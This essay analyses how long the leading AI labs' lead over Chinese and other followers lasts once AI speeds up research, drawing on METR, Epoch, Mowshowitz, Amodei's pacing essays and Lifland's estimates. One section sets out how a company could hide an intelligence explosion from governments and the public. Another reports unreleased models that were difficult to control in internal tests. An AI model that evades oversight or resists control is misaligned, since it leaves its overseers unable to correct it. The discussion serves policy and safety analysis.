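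If China merged its labs, the leader would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power as its Chinese rival. At tenfold growth a year, that alone would give it a lead of two to four months, close to the lower end of the lead in the scenario. But DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai still compete with one another, and the gap in computing power between individual labs is much larger. That may be why the current lead looks slightly longer than the scenario's forecast. A merger could shrink the lead without any increase in copying.

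These leads give a larger advantage as research speeds up. In *AI 2027*, by January 2027 the leading company's AI has tripled the speed at which the company improves its algorithms. Algorithms account for about half of all AI progress in the scenario, so overall progress is roughly twice as fast as normal. If progress is normally tenfold a year, a six-month lead gives a 3.2-fold advantage at the normal rate and a tenfold advantage at twice that rate.

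In Gan's model, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, again an assumption from the AI Futures Project. The first half of the capability index takes about 15 months and the second half takes three. The follower starts six months behind. If neither side slows down, Gan's equations put the follower only about a third of the way along the index when the leader reaches the end. By then the lag has shrunk to about five months, but the capability gap is more than ten times as wide as at the start. More than half of that widening happens in the last three months.

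## Would copying keep pace once AI systems do the research?

If AI systems made research ten times faster, followers would have to copy ten times faster too, or the gap in ability would grow. Whether they could keep up depends on what takes time when one lab copies another and how much of the leader's work they can see.

AI has already started to speed up research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. In *Quickly, There's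 No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at a little under 50%.

METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, and messier work may be improving more slowly. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI's staff use its models. From June to October, the length of tasks the models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so both findings could be right.

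### The stages of a lag

A follower has to notice an advance, work out the method, run experiments, train a model and release it. The table shows what might happen to a seven-month lag if AI made working out the method ten times faster and experiments twice as fast. The three months for training is Epoch AI's round figure, and the other times are illustrative.

| Stage | Time now | With AI researchers | What still limits the follower |
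|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the advance | 1 month | 1 month | What the leader reveals |
| Working out the method | 6 weeks | 4 or 5 days | Missing details |
| Running experiments | 1 month | 2 weeks | Chips |
| Training | 3 months | 3 months | Chips and calendar time |
| Release | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | Safety tests and preparation |
| Total | 7 months | about 5 months | |

AI tools can read every new paper and test a rival's model on the day it comes out, but they can't test a model the rival keeps to itself. Mowshowitz notes that a steady acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when its internal models are included with its public ones. Even so, followers may not need to see much. A rumour was enough to start OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, and METR has now told every lab that AI can roughly double the speed of research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from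 METR's report, saying it could have helped competitors speed up their own work.

AI should shorten the work of figuring out the method more than any other stage. An AI can read the public clues, suggest dozens of ways to fill the gaps and write the code for each. In 2025, Asankhaya Sharma built an open version of AlphaEvolve in six days, with much weaker models than today's.

If AI systems propose ten times as many versions of a method, a lab with the same chips can't test them all at the same scale. It can run smaller tests or choose more carefully which versions to test, but some methods show their value only in large runs. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop research from accelerating further. However, Anthropic redacted that analysis too, and a lab with so many chips would be the last to run short.

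Training takes calendar time even if the follower knows exactly what to do. The three months apply mainly to a new base model. A follower that already has a good one, as DeepSeek did before R1, can add a new kind of post-training much sooner. A follower can also use the finished model for its own research before releasing it. A slow release therefore adds more to the lag that outsiders measure than to the lag that matters in a research race.

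These delays affect the leader as well. If every important advance needed a three-month training run, the leader could hardly improve ten times faster, however clever its AI researchers were. Followers fall further behind mainly because of delays the leader doesn't share, such as the time it takes to find out what the leader has done or to get chips the leader already has.

### Why leads could grow

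The leading lab can use its best model for research before any rival has one as good. Epoch AI calls this a wildcard that could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in computing power stays the same, because the leading lab can also run more copies of the better model.

In the earlier illustrative model, the speed of copying greatly affects the leader's advantage even when AI has only doubled the speed of the leader's own research. The model starts with a four-month lag and a 2.2-fold advantage in effective compute. If the leader's research becomes twice as fast while the follower's older models make its research only 30% faster, the lag grows to 5.4 months and the advantage to about eightfold. If copying also becomes twice as fast, the lag is 2.7 months and the advantage is 2.8-fold, only slightly larger than at the start.

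Keeping a model internal also stops rivals from distilling it. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). An Anthropic mathematician had used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so outsiders have seen some of what these models can do, but they can't train on the models' answers.

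The main motive in this debate is safety, but a commercial motive would have the same effect on followers. The sources also said the new models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A lab that doesn't trust a model may hesitate to let it run thousands of experiments or rewrite training code, which limits how much a leader gains by keeping it internal.

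Staff who change jobs might also take less knowledge with them. If AI systems ran most of the experiments and made thousands of small improvements to the code, each person might know only a fraction of those improvements. A rival could hire the head of the project and still have to rediscover most of the details. But the details would then be stored in files, which are easier to steal than knowledge in people's heads.

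### Could a lab speed up in secret?

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether a company could hide an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every field. The essay rates this as somewhat unlikely but plausible. A company might want secrecy to keep rivals from racing harder, to avoid theft, or to stop its government from slowing it down or taking it over. It would also have less reason to sell its best model if using the model for research was worth more.

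Large projects are hard to keep secret because hundreds of people have to keep quiet. A few scientists could instead direct thousands of AI workers. The company could record everything the AI workers wrote, erase their memories and give each one only the information it needed. It could move its other human employees to unrelated projects, which would look less suspicious than dismissing them.

Money is a bigger obstacle. The essay's main guess for the cost is $10 billion to $100 billion, but this is very uncertain, and the full range is $70 million to $2 trillion. Private investors have financed projects of that size, including a $54 billion gas development in Australia, but they usually knew what they were buying. An AI company could keep selling weaker models, or give a few customers in a lucrative field such as quantitative finance limited access to better ones.

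Employees could still raise the alarm, though people might dismiss a vague warning as more AI hype. Satellite pictures wouldn't show whether a company was using AI to do research, because a data centre that serves customers looks much like one running AI researchers. Outsiders could try to work out whether a company had far more computing power than its customers needed, but they would have to know how much each of its models used.

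In the discussion below the essay, its author argues that takeoff could look discontinuous to people outside a company even if its staff saw smooth progress. If the company released models at the usual intervals while its research accelerated, each release would be a bigger jump than the last.

The 2025 essay says companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. By November 2026, Axios' sources were describing a large difference. But more than two dozen people had told a reporter about it, and Anthropic had let METR publish its main conclusions. So far, the leading labs have kept their methods for speeding up more secret than the speedup itself.

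### Why followers could keep up

Labs that trail the leaders can also use AI systems to do research. If the best Chinese models are six or seven months behind, Chinese labs can now do research with models about as good as the ones American labs were using in the spring. The gap may be even smaller in agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects programs by itself. This skill matters most here because AI research is mostly software work, and ChinaTalk argues that it is where Chinese labs have learned most from American models.

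Coding is also hard to protect from distillation. A lab can hide its model's reasoning, but the customer still sees which files the model edited and which tests it ran, because most of this happens on the customer's computer. The follower can check the resulting code and train on what works. ChinaTalk also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Other models improved a lot when they trained on these reconstructions. But none of this works with a model that the leader never lets customers use.

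The leading labs could stay level with one another without copying. Anthropic and OpenAI reached several of the same results at about the same time in 2026, and both expect AI to take over much of their research. In the comments on the essay on secret explosions, its author suggests that more than one developer, perhaps three, might attempt an intelligence explosion at the same time. These labs would compete with one another while pulling away from followers with fewer chips. Takeoff could then be confined to a handful of labs, which would make it much less local than if it were confined to a single project.

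Stealing a model's weights could shrink a lag faster than any of these, because the thief would not have to work out the method or train the model. If the stolen model was good at AI research, it could also help the thief find out how the leader had trained it.

A lab that stole a model would still need chips to run it. A Chinese lab with a sixteenth of an American lab's computing power could run roughly a sixteenth as many copies of the stolen model, so its research would soon fall behind again. If the frontier were moving ten times faster than today, a model stolen a month ago would be as outdated as one stolen ten months ago is now. One theft could therefore let a follower catch up briefly, but keeping up would take repeated thefts or much more computing power.

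Anthropic is preparing for such attempts. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) describes highly restricted computing clusters for the company's most sensitive models, which should make their weights harder to steal. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into similar clusters to protect its algorithms. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems, a number that Amodei considers typical of what AI is now finding across the industry. Fixing these issues should make future thefts harder, but finding so many means that the leading labs had been much easier to break into than they knew.

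### Why a lead limits slowing down

A lab that slows down by itself gives its rivals time to pass it. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

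In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts this pressure as a real limit but still argues for slowing down. Amodei thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. Amodei also believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The essay proposes placing outside evaluators in each company, coordinating among democratic countries, and attempting to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

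Until there is a global agreement, Amodei wants the American lead to be as large as possible, because it gives democracies time to be cautious. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. These measures would also protect Anthropic's business, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

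Amodei would like to slow AI development for longer than the current American lead allows. Mathur reports that he puts American models six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the leading American companies only a few months apart. Slowing for a year or two would use up the whole American lead unless Chinese labs slowed as well. If a single leading company slowed alone, its rivals would catch up even sooner, because the nearest ones are other American labs. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

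In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but announced smaller steps. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on future models. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

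*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would gain. The estimates are medians from a model of how AI speeds up its own development, and the uncertainty is large.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model throughout takeoff | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
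| 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model from January 2027 | 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

The six-week delay gains so little because research continues during it, and the later training run can start with better methods. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than two to three days. The acceleration comes from each model helping to build the next, and a waiting period gains more because it interrupts that process every time.

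A waiting period also reduces the leader's main advantage, early use of its own best model. If only Anthropic waits, its rivals get up to two weeks to catch up with each new model. If Anthropic sold a model during its own waiting period, a competitor could use that model for research before Anthropic did. This can't happen for now, because Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. If every lab waited, none would gain an advantage from the rule, and followers would have slightly longer to copy each advance before the next one arrived.

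Lifland objects that the American lead is nowhere near long enough for Amodei's approach. The AI Futures Project thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China.

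Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the existing lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially because a follower that caught up might not push the frontier much further by itself. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a leader can give up a lot of computing power without losing all of its lead. If American labs had 16 times as much as Chinese labs and gave up half, they would still have eight times as much. On a logarithmic scale, that is three-quarters of the original advantage, or about 10 months of the 13-month lead that computing power should produce before accounting for distillation.

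Qian questions whether any lead would be enough to persuade American policymakers to slow down. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say they would be more comfortable slowing down if the United States were further ahead, but none of them could say how far ahead it had to be. Judging by the policies they favoured, Qian concluded that they would always want a larger lead than the current one.

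Qian thinks much of this anxiety comes from supposed Chinese advantages that have little effect on the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use the surplus for AI without more advanced chips. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, so labs in both countries pretrain largely on the same, mostly Western material.

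Amodei is right that a lead limits how long one side can slow down alone, but the objection shows a gap in his reasoning. Unless somebody says how long a slowdown should last and how large a lead it requires, no measurement of the lead can justify starting one. Some ways of widening the lead would also defeat the purpose. Qian says Americans hope to widen it partly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but that is the process Amodei wants to slow.
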